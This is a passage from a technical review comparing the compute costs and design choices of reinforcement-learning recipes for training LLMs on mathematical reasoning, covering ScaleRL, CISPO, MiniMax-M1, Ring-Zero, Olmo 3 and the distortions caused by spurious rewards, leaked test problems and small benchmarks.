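ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses were cut off at the length limit. In the group's experience, training at this batch size usually broke down once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. With ScaleRL, that share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The recipe from the Chinese company MiniMax was also stable, and longer training closely followed its predicted curve.

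Khatri and colleagues' main argument for fitting curves is that a recipe can look better in a short run and still perform worse by the end of a longer one. In slides for the ICLR conference, they warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling.

The tested recipes differed from the published ones. DAPO's dynamic sampling stalled some GPUs in the group's software, so the group started from a larger batch of 1,280 responses and dropped the uninformative ones. More than 768 usually remained, which may have given DAPO a slight advantage. The upper clipping limit was 0.26 instead of ByteDance's 0.28, and the starting model had already learned to reason. The ranking is evidence about how the algorithms perform on this model, but it doesn't show how each would do on Qwen2.5-32B.

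### CISPO and GSPO

GRPO and DAPO ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, keeps the token and caps its weight instead. In the notation used for DAPO, it increases

J = (1/Σᵢ Lᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ Aᵢ ln pᵢₜ, where wᵢₜ = min(ρᵢₜ, c)

Here pᵢₜ is the model's current probability for token t of response i, ρᵢₜ is the ratio of that probability to its probability at generation, and c is the cap. The program treats w as a constant when computing the parameter update.

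Suppose a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.01 when the model generated it and now has a probability of 0.03, a ratio of 3. DAPO stops learning from the token once the ratio passes 1.26. CISPO with a cap of 4 gives it a weight of 3, and would limit the weight to 4 if the ratio rose to 10. Rare tokens that start a new line of reasoning therefore keep influencing training under CISPO.

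GSPO instead uses one ratio for the whole response. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training and was easier to use. It gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, whereas GSPO's published clipping limits worked poorly on this model and the group had to find larger ones. Several GSPO runs also collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8B model but not for the larger one.

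DAPO's loss was sensitive to its upper limit. A commentary on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives fitted ceilings of 0.530 with a limit of 0.26 and 0.480 with 0.27. It is a little hard to believe that so small a change caused so large a drop. The runs were short and the recipe was unstable, so the noise may exceed the 0.02 estimated for ScaleRL, which is more stable. But even if half of the difference is noise, a group that picks the wrong limit could blame the algorithm for poor tuning.

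### Precision, pipelining and normalization

The programs that generate responses and the ones that update the model use different code, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The ratio ρ compares these probabilities, so it contains small errors even when the model has not changed. The errors are largest in the last layer, which produces the probabilities. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A change of algorithm is unlikely to have a larger effect, even though this fix does not alter how the model learns from a reward.

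PipelineRL mainly saves time. In the usual setup, some GPUs generate a batch of responses, then others train on it, and a few long responses can delay the whole process. With PipelineRL, the generating GPUs never stop. They receive new parameters as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a response, and continue with the updated model. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) puts the combined output from these mid-response updates and a continuous supply of new questions at more than four times that of a standard setup.

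In Khatri and colleagues' tests, PipelineRL reached its performance ceiling much faster than the usual method. They credit less idle time and fresher responses, since each update uses text from a more recent version of the model. Less idle time saves GPU time but not FLOP, while fresher responses could save both. Because the paper measures compute in GPU-hours, its curve doesn't show how much each contributed. The paper inconsistently describes this choice as mainly affecting efficiency in its summary, but lists it in an appendix among the few that also change the ceiling. The measured difference in the ceiling was slight.

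Three ways of normalizing advantages performed about equally well: dividing by the spread of scores for each question, as GRPO does; dividing by the spread for the whole batch; and not dividing at all, as in Dr. GRPO. The last two are almost the same method, because dividing the whole batch by one number leaves the relative weights of the questions unchanged, and the optimizer that the group used largely cancels out changes in overall scale. GRPO's version does change the relative weights, but it differs strongly from the other two only on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

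### Removing one choice at a time

After putting ScaleRL together, the group undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The changes included restoring DAPO's loss, using lower precision in the last layer, alternating generation and training, and restoring GRPO's normalization. All the versions had ceilings within 0.02 of one another.

This differs from the first round of tests, where CISPO and 32-bit precision each raised the ceiling a lot. The choices most likely overlap. If several prevent the same instability, adding the first helps greatly, and removing any single one does little harm. VAPO showed the opposite pattern because its components depended on each other. ScaleRL keeps 32-bit precision partly because it helped the larger model, even with the rest of the recipe in place.

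The remaining differences were in speed. With the ceiling fixed at the average for all versions, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the two curves had the same midpoint, DAPO's loss would need 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain. Avoiding that extra compute is useful on a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, but it would take more than four such savings, compounded, to halve the compute needed.

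### Dividing a sampling budget

ScaleRL mostly keeps the number of responses per question at 16. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 H200-hours on how to choose that number. They count compute as responses:

C = questions per update × responses per question × updates

A run limited to one million responses, with 32 questions per update, can make about 3,900 updates at 8 responses per question or 61 at 512.

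Cheng and colleagues tried from 8 to 2,048 responses per question. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on an easy set, which it solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. Few responses and many updates worked best with small compute budgets. As the budget grew, the best number of responses rose and then levelled off, reaching 512 on the easy set when each update used 32 questions, and a lower number on the hard set. The general trend was the same with PPO and CISPO as with GRPO.

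More responses improved results on the two sets for different reasons. On easy problems, they made the model more consistent, so it more often got all four attempts right. On hard problems, they helped it find at least one correct answer to questions it had never solved. Very large groups were wasteful on the hard problems because most of the extra responses went to questions that stayed unsolved.

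ScaleRL found no clear trend across 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per question, with all ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610. Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch constant, so more responses per question meant fewer questions. In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues let the batch grow, which mixes the effect of more responses with that of a larger batch, and larger batches eventually did better in ScaleRL as well. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the batch, many responses per question still gave better results on the easy set if the run was long enough, but results on the hard set were irregular. They also tested a much wider range than ScaleRL, which stopped at 32 responses, so the apparent conflict may arise because the two studies looked at different parts of the same curve.

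They agree on the more general point that small groups, small batches and short token limits all speed up early progress but lower the final score. BroRL's switch from 16 to 512 responses late in training is consistent with this.

Cheng and colleagues also found that comparing batch sizes requires adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Raising it in proportion to the square root of the batch size worked best. Without this adjustment, a large batch can look inefficient only because its updates are too small.

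### How much of the loss function is necessary

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one by one. Their simplest successful version, RGRA, keeps the group advantages and the KL penalty but has no probability ratio and no clipping. The table gives average scores on five English mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
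|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, above-average responses only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Raw reward, no group advantage | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

In 27 comparisons, including Chinese and science tests, RGRA beat GRPO 17 times, lost 9 times and tied once. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six, so the results are better evidence that the clip can be dropped than that dropping it helps. Group advantages and learning from wrong answers look more important. The smallest model's responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps when it had no wrong answers to learn from.

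*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) also suggests that learning from wrong answers helps. It compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, using the same questions and checker. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, with new responses each time, closed about 30% of the gap, so stale responses explain some of it. GRPO's use of wrong answers could explain the rest, but the study covers only one artificial counting task.

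The RGRA and ScaleRL results conflict less than they first appear to. Clipping matters when the model trains on responses from an older version of itself, and RGRA's formula assumes responses from the current version. In ScaleRL, the model being trained could be up to eight steps ahead of the version generating responses, and the loss function was one of the most important choices. Also, neither CISPO nor RGRA discards a token because its probability has changed too much.

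Carrino and colleagues worked at a very different scale, however. They trained on 1,800 grade-school problems, adjusted only about a tenth as many parameters as full training would, and limited responses to 512 tokens, which made long reasoning impossible. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), rankings changed with model size, including whether clipping single tokens or whole responses worked better, which gives a reason to be careful about extending such results.

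### Few model families, all fine-tuned beforehand

Cheng et al. and Carrino et al. used only instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. ScaleRL's two models had also been fine-tuned. None of the three studies tested zero RL, the setting used by R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. SimpleRL-Zoo found that fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B before RL lowered its final score, so the best recipe for a tuned model may not be the best for a base model.

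The starting model also affects the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models that predicted text better after pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the link grew stronger with more reinforcement learning. Interconnects criticizes ScaleRL for giving no guidance on which base model to choose or how other training data would change the curves. It adds that an 8B model fine-tuned on reasoning text can usually solve most problems like those in Polaris-53K.

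ScaleRL directly compares models only once. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 0.710, ten points above the 8B model under the standard recipe. It outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the extra compute for pre-training the larger model.

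## MiniMax-M1, Ring-Zero and other open runs on newer models

Llama 4 Scout's lead over the 8B model suggests that a stronger starting model can replace a good deal of reinforcement learning. The larger open runs of 2025 and 2026 started from newer models than R1-Zero did and were meant to reach higher scores. MiniMax-M1 and Olmo 3, the two whose compute is easiest to estimate, each still took more GPU-hours than R1-Zero.

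### MiniMax-M1

In June 2025 MiniMax, which introduced the CISPO loss, released M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the full reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost $534,700 to rent. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost corresponds to about 267,000 H800-hours, or 2.6 times R1-Zero's total.

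MiniMax-M1 scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 answers per question, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax first trained it with a limit of 40,000 tokens per response, then raised the limit in stages to 80,000. The 40K version scored 83.3%, so the model was ahead of both of DeepSeek's models before the limit went up. Some of the compute also went to logic puzzles, programming, software repair and general tasks such as creative writing.

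The rental cost excludes the training done before reinforcement learning. MiniMax continued pre-training its base model on 7.5 trillion tokens, raising the share of science, code, books and reasoning text to 70%, and then fine-tuned it on long step-by-step responses. Assuming 6 operations per active parameter per token, the extra pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 200 times the estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

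MiniMax tested CISPO separately on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's questions, and matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps. The test kept DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so both runs probably discarded similar shares of their responses, and half the steps should mean roughly half the responses. Because the starting model was the same, this reduction comes from the learning algorithm. Its size depends on how well MiniMax ran DAPO, and ScaleRL later found a much smaller advantage for CISPO once the rest of the recipe was in place.

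M1's design also saves compute. Standard attention needs more compute per token as the response gets longer, so MiniMax replaced it in seven of every eight layers with lightning attention, which needs less. MiniMax calculates that M1 uses less than half of DeepSeek-R1's FLOP to generate 64,000 tokens and about a quarter to generate 100,000. M1 probably needs no less compute than R1 for short responses, because it has more active parameters.

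### Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Ant Group and three Chinese universities, is much closer to DeepSeek's original experiment. Its larger model has a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active, and began as a base model with no fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training had four stages:

| Stage | Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | CISPO-style loss with a KL penalty | 89.1 |
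| Self-distillation | Fine-tuning the original base model on its trained version's shortest correct responses, after trimming | 92.3 |
| Second reinforcement learning | Loss divided by response length, no KL penalty | 93.5 |
| Third reinforcement learning | Separate short, medium and long modes | 82.3 to 93.2 |

Only the first stage is comparable with R1-Zero. It lasted 3,600 steps, against R1-Zero's 10,400, and finished 11 points higher. The length limit started at 4K tokens and doubled every 800 steps, so only the last 400 steps used the full 64K limit.

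The compute is harder to estimate because the paper gives the hardware (320 H200s) but not the training time. It reports a batch size of 512, a mini-batch size of 32 and 16 responses per question, but doesn't specify whether the batch sizes count questions or responses. If they count questions, the settings match DeepSeek's exactly, with 512 questions per generation round and 32 per update. A step would then be either one update on 512 responses, for a total of 1.8 million responses, or a full round of 8,192, for a total of up to 29 million.

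The hardware makes the smaller total more likely. The length limit averaged about 20,000 tokens over the 3,600 steps. If responses averaged half that, which is a guess, the first stage took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP on the smaller count and 1.9 × 10²³ on the larger, including the reference model. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100. At the 2% of peak speed that DeepCoder's GPUs averaged, 320 H200s would need three weeks for the smaller total and nearly a year for the larger.

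On that reading, Ring-Zero used about as much reinforcement-learning compute in total as R1-Zero and must have passed 77.9% on AIME with less. It passed that score somewhere before step 3,600, but the paper shows the curve only as a chart, so the exact step is unclear.

The researchers also trained a model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active, in the same way. It reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps, close to the 71.0% that DeepSeek first reported for R1-Zero after roughly 8,000 steps. If each step used the same number of responses in both runs, the smaller model needed two-thirds as many responses and a fifth as much arithmetic per token. At equal response lengths, that would be about an eighth of the compute. The real saving is probably smaller, because the model spent its last 2,000 steps with a 64K limit. Much of the saving may also come from a better base model. The model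 never reached 77.9% through reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning the same base on the trillion-parameter model's responses raised it to 86.2%.

In experiments on the smaller model, CISPO raised the reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, and the three became unstable in the same order. Training also collapsed without the KL penalty, although Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO had both worked without one.

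Raising the token limit on responses was often a poor use of compute. Doubling it from 16K to 32K made responses nearly twice as long but barely improved the reward. The model even wrote more on easy questions that it already answered correctly.

### Olmo 3 and INTELLECT-3

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the final reinforcement-learning runs for the first 32-billion-parameter version took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. They then continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 H100s. If the first five days used the same number of GPUs, the total is about 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 at $2 per hour.

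The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024. Its score and GPU time are close to those of DeepSeek-R1, whose whole pipeline took 147,000 H800-hours. This similarity doesn't rule out progress between the two. Olmo's run also included training in coding, instruction-following and general chat, and its starting model had already learned from other models' reasoning. The run used GRPO with most of the changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, including the higher clipping limit, token-level loss and no division by the standard deviation.

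Ettinger and colleagues report the work around the final run in unusual detail. To choose a learning rate for fine-tuning, they tried four values, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than the first five days of reinforcement learning used. They estimate that the whole project cost $2.75 million, excluding the extra 21 days.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 90.8% on AIME 2024. The team used 512 H200s for two months, or roughly 737,000 GPU-hours, but that total includes fine-tuning and many smaller experiments as well as reinforcement learning.

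The first round of fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, trained the base model on about 217 billion tokens, mostly from datasets of reasoning generated by an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. It took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the estimate for R1-Zero's entire run.

Small differences between these models' scores mean little, because Senghaas and colleagues list the updated DeepSeek-R1 at 83.2% on AIME 2024, while MiniMax lists the same model at 91.4%.

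### Why these totals are only upper bounds

A run that ends at 86% must have passed 77.9% earlier, so its total compute is at least as much as it needed for the lower score. How much earlier depends on the training curve, and several of these models had probably passed one or both marks before reinforcement learning began:

| Run | Starting point | GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Final AIME 2024 | Passed 47% | Passed 77.9% |
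|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | Fine-tuned model | 267,000 (H800) | 86.0 | Probably before the run | By the end of the 40K stage |
| Ring-Zero, 1 trillion, first stage | Base model | – | 89.1 | During the run | During the run |
| Ring-Zero, 104 billion, first stage | Base model | – | 71.7 | During the run | Never |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fine-tuned model | About 140,000 (H100) | 80.6 | Probably before the run | Probably late in the run |
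| INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned model | Part of 737,000 (H200) | 90.8 | Probably before the run | Possibly before the run |

The entries marked "probably" and "possibly" are inferences from similar models. DeepSeek's 32B distilled model scored above 70% with no reinforcement learning, and Ring-Zero's smaller model reached 86.2% through fine-tuning alone.

A model that starts above 47% needs no reinforcement learning to reach that level, so its run provides no evidence about whether the algorithm has become more efficient, however much compute it used.

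Even if we knew exactly when a run passed 47% on AIME, the compute used by then would overstate what that score requires. Developers who want a high final score choose long response limits, large batches and many responses per question. The ScaleRL and *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments showed that these choices slow early progress. A group that wanted only 47% would choose different settings.

MiniMax-M1's total doesn't lower the upper bound on the compute needed to reach the 77.9% target, because R1-Zero reached it in less than half as many GPU-hours. The newest runs are even less useful for estimating the compute needed to reach the old targets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 80 million responses over twelve training jobs, about 15 times R1-Zero's total. The setup could use up to 8,576 GPUs to generate text and 1,920 to update parameters. The final model scores 96.9%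 on AIME 2026, but much of the training was for long tasks involving tools.

### Speed-ups from training systems

Better software has reduced GPU time without making each response more informative. INTELLECT-3 generated 4,096 responses per step, which took about 1,500 seconds on 480 H200s, or 200 GPU-hours. Its system updated the model in the middle of a response, as PipelineRL does. Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long without these mid-response updates.

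Ettinger and colleagues estimate that static batching, in which GPUs wait for the longest response in each batch, would have wasted up to 54% of their compute. They instead used continuous batching, which starts a new response as soon as an old one ends. After several such improvements, they repeated a 7B run and reached similar performance in 6 days instead of about 15. They report a fourfold overall speed-up in their reinforcement learning.

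These savings are hard to separate completely from changes to the algorithm. When generation never stops, some responses come from older versions of the model, and the learning rule has to allow for that. Olmo's 6-day run added truncated importance sampling, which corrects for differences between the generating and training programs. INTELLECT-3 discarded responses written by more than eight versions of the model. It also used IcePop, which ignores any token whose probability in training was less than half or more than five times its probability at generation.

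In Ring-Zero's tests on its smaller model, the run without any correction collapsed within about 800 steps, and the run with IcePop failed at around step 2,700. Training stayed stable when the researchers instead calculated the ratio by dividing the training program's probabilities by the generating program's. A fast system may therefore need a change to the algorithm to complete a long run.

Lower numerical precision can also speed up training, but the best-documented precision changes in these runs were increases. MiniMax found that rewards would not rise until it computed the last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the training and generation programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. Ring-Zero also used 32-bit precision for part of the attention calculation. Both changes add some arithmetic but offset it by preventing failed runs.

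MiniMax reduced the number of tokens it generated by stopping any response in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. This reduces FLOP as well as GPU time. Continuous generation and better batching mainly reduce idle time, so repeating R1-Zero with them might take half the GPU-hours but about the same FLOP.

### Small runs on Qwen3 in 2026

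Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) give recent compute figures for much smaller runs in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the DAPO method on 14,100 questions from the DAPO dataset, with eight responses per question and up to seven passes through the data. They repeated each run with three or five random seeds. They used GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU.

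| Model | Length limit | GPU-hours per seed | Average of five tests | AIME 2024 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4K | 100–250 | 20.1 → 24.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 100–250 | 20.2 → 28.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4K | 200–250 | 28.0 → 36.1 | 32.4 |

In September 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers and $7 to $11 from the largest cloud companies, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). One seed would cost roughly $200 to $900 at specialist rates. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for its H800s, which is still at the bottom of the specialist range, so cheaper GPU rental does not explain falling costs.

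None of these models came close to o1-preview's 44.6%. Dilkes and colleagues had turned off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode and kept responses short, so these scores are not the best the models can do. Dilkes and colleagues report only average scores for the untrained models, with no separate figure for AIME 2024. In a separate test on four competition exams, including AIME 2024, training raised the 1.7B model's average from 8.0% to 10.4% and the 4B model's from 14.4% to 22.9%. Some of the 4B model's gain came from learning to finish within the 4K limit, which 21.6% of its responses hit before training and 1.2% hit afterwards.

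SimpleRL-Zoo used a similar amount of GPU time, 240 H100-hours, to train Qwen2.5-7B in 2025, and the model scored only 15.6% on AIME 2024. The 4B model scored twice as high, but Alibaba had already trained it to reason, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, came from better reinforcement learning.

The compute used per seed also understates how much is needed for a reliable result. At the 8K limit, AIME scores had a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. The experiments in the paper took about 6,500 GPU-hours. The whole project, including trial runs and software development, took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, at least 40 times as many as any single run.

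## How starting models, leaked problems and noisy tests distort the comparison

Most of the smaller recipes started from a Qwen model or a distilled model built on one. Alibaba releases the Qwen models but not their training text, so other groups can't easily tell how much of a final score came from reinforcement learning and how much from earlier training.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

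| Reward | What scored 1 | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Majority | The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | Any response with a boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Every reward clearly improved performance within the first 50 steps. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained the same way mostly did not improve or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

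Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. After training, over 90% did, even with the worst rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If those accuracies had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 points, so the increase in code explains only part of the 21-point gain.

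Random rewards affect training even though a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clip. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, the clip blocks further increases but not decreases, and below the lower limit it blocks only further decreases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token that is already very likely can never reach the upper limit. Clipping can therefore only push that token's probability up, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

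Researchers still disagree about this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the responses are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists clipping, leaked test problems and general model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open. Whatever the mechanism, the starting model clearly matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, one from pre-training and one from a later stage, on identical responses with identical random rewards and got different results.

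The gains are also smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with other published results for the same models, and argue that the papers' scores were often too low. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH500 before reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, got 64.3% with settings better suited to the model. Measured from 64.3%, the gain was about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct ones.

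In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues reported that 240 GPU-hours of training raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 8.6% to 24.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% before training and 22.7% after it. The final scores nearly agree, but the gain shrinks from 15 points to 2, so the GPU-hours per point gained rise from about 16 to 120. Part of any such gain comes from learning the answer format, as the template tests in the Dr. GRPO paper also suggested.

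### Base models given many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether trained models can solve problems that their base models cannot. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct, with k as high as 1,024 on AIME 2024.

The trained models did much better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO's 32B model initially led their base models by up to nearly 30 points. Qwen2.5-7B eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that SimpleRL-Zoo's trained version solved.

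Some correct AIME answers may be lucky guesses, since answers run from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The Tsinghua group therefore removed problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones remaining. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The group found the same pattern in coding, where lucky guesses are not a concern.

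If training mainly increases the frequency of solutions the model can already produce, the compute it needs depends on how frequent they were at the start. With 16 responses per question, 81% of these groups contain a correct response if the model is right 10% of the time, but only 1.6% do if it is right 0.1% of the time. The weaker model would need about 50 times as many responses to get the same number of groups with a correct response to reinforce. Pre-training that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 10% would remove most of that compute with no change to the learning algorithm.

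The choice of algorithm made much less difference. The Tsinghua group trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and tested them on 821 held-out competition problems. The base model scored 10.2%, and the trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1%. DAPO scored 26.5% and needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the others.

Distillation does seem to add abilities that the base model lacks. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. A recipe that starts from a distilled model therefore already has access to solutions that zero RL might never find.

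### Evidence that training adds new abilities

Several groups dispute the Tsinghua conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that training encourages correct reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but attribute the fall to overtraining. If a model gets one of eight responses right, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that question cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the responses more alike and so hurt performance on other questions. During training, some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model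 lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Stronger evidence is that when they trained only on questions with no correct response among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Longer training may also help. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL's long runs kept widening the range of problems solved on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that hard problems add little to the average score but do the most to extend what a model can solve, and that long training helps most when the base model starts out weak. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR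 for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, but it used guidance from a teacher, which may be the source of the new ability.

Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control all of the model's training data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, small models trained first on human games and then, with reinforcement learning, on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made the model more likely to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

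These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning is strictly limited to the base model's ability, but the starting model still affects how much compute a recipe needs. In the chess experiments, models with more pre-training started higher and also improved faster under reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Subtracting the starting score is therefore not enough to compare recipes with different starting models.

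### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems by giving it the first part of each one and having it complete the rest. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
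|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AMC is an easier competition from the same organisers as AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Both Qwen models completed several AIME 2024 problems but none from the two tests published after their release, a difference that is hard to explain unless problems had leaked into their training data.

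Wu and colleagues argue that leaks also explain the success of random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This rules out the idea that any strong model improves under any reward. But long arithmetic is very different from competition mathematics, and Qwen's habit of writing code may be less useful for it, so the clipping explanation could still be partly right.

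Newer Qwen models may have the same problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved substantially when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not. Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however. Shao and colleagues also tested their models on AIME 2025, which postdates the training text of all of them. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

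Leaked problems make a target score easier to reach. Suppose a model has memorised six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the number that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete, and answers all six correctly. A score of 47% requires 14 correct answers, so the model needs to solve only eight of the other 24 problems, or 33%. Its training run will use less compute than one that has to reach 47% on unfamiliar problems.

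Two recipes with the same starting model share any advantage from leaked problems, so the leak distorts the ratio of their compute totals less than it distorts each total. DeepSeek's 32B run, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO all started from Qwen2.5-32B, which Wu and colleagues did not include in this test. The distortion is greater when one starting model is newer than the other, though LiveCodeBench limits it for coding by grouping problems by date.

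### How precisely 30 problems can measure a model

If a model's true accuracy on problems of this kind is 47%, the standard error from the choice of 30 problems is

√(0.47 × 0.53/30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. An equally good set of 30 could easily have given it 38% or 56%. This figure assumes that the model either always or never solves a given problem. If its success rates were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the error would be about 5 points. Sampling 64 answers to each problem reduces the variation between attempts, but it does nothing about the choice of problems.

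When two recipes are tested on the same exam, some of this error cancels, because an unusually easy set of problems raises both scores. The full error applies to any claim about competition mathematics in general.

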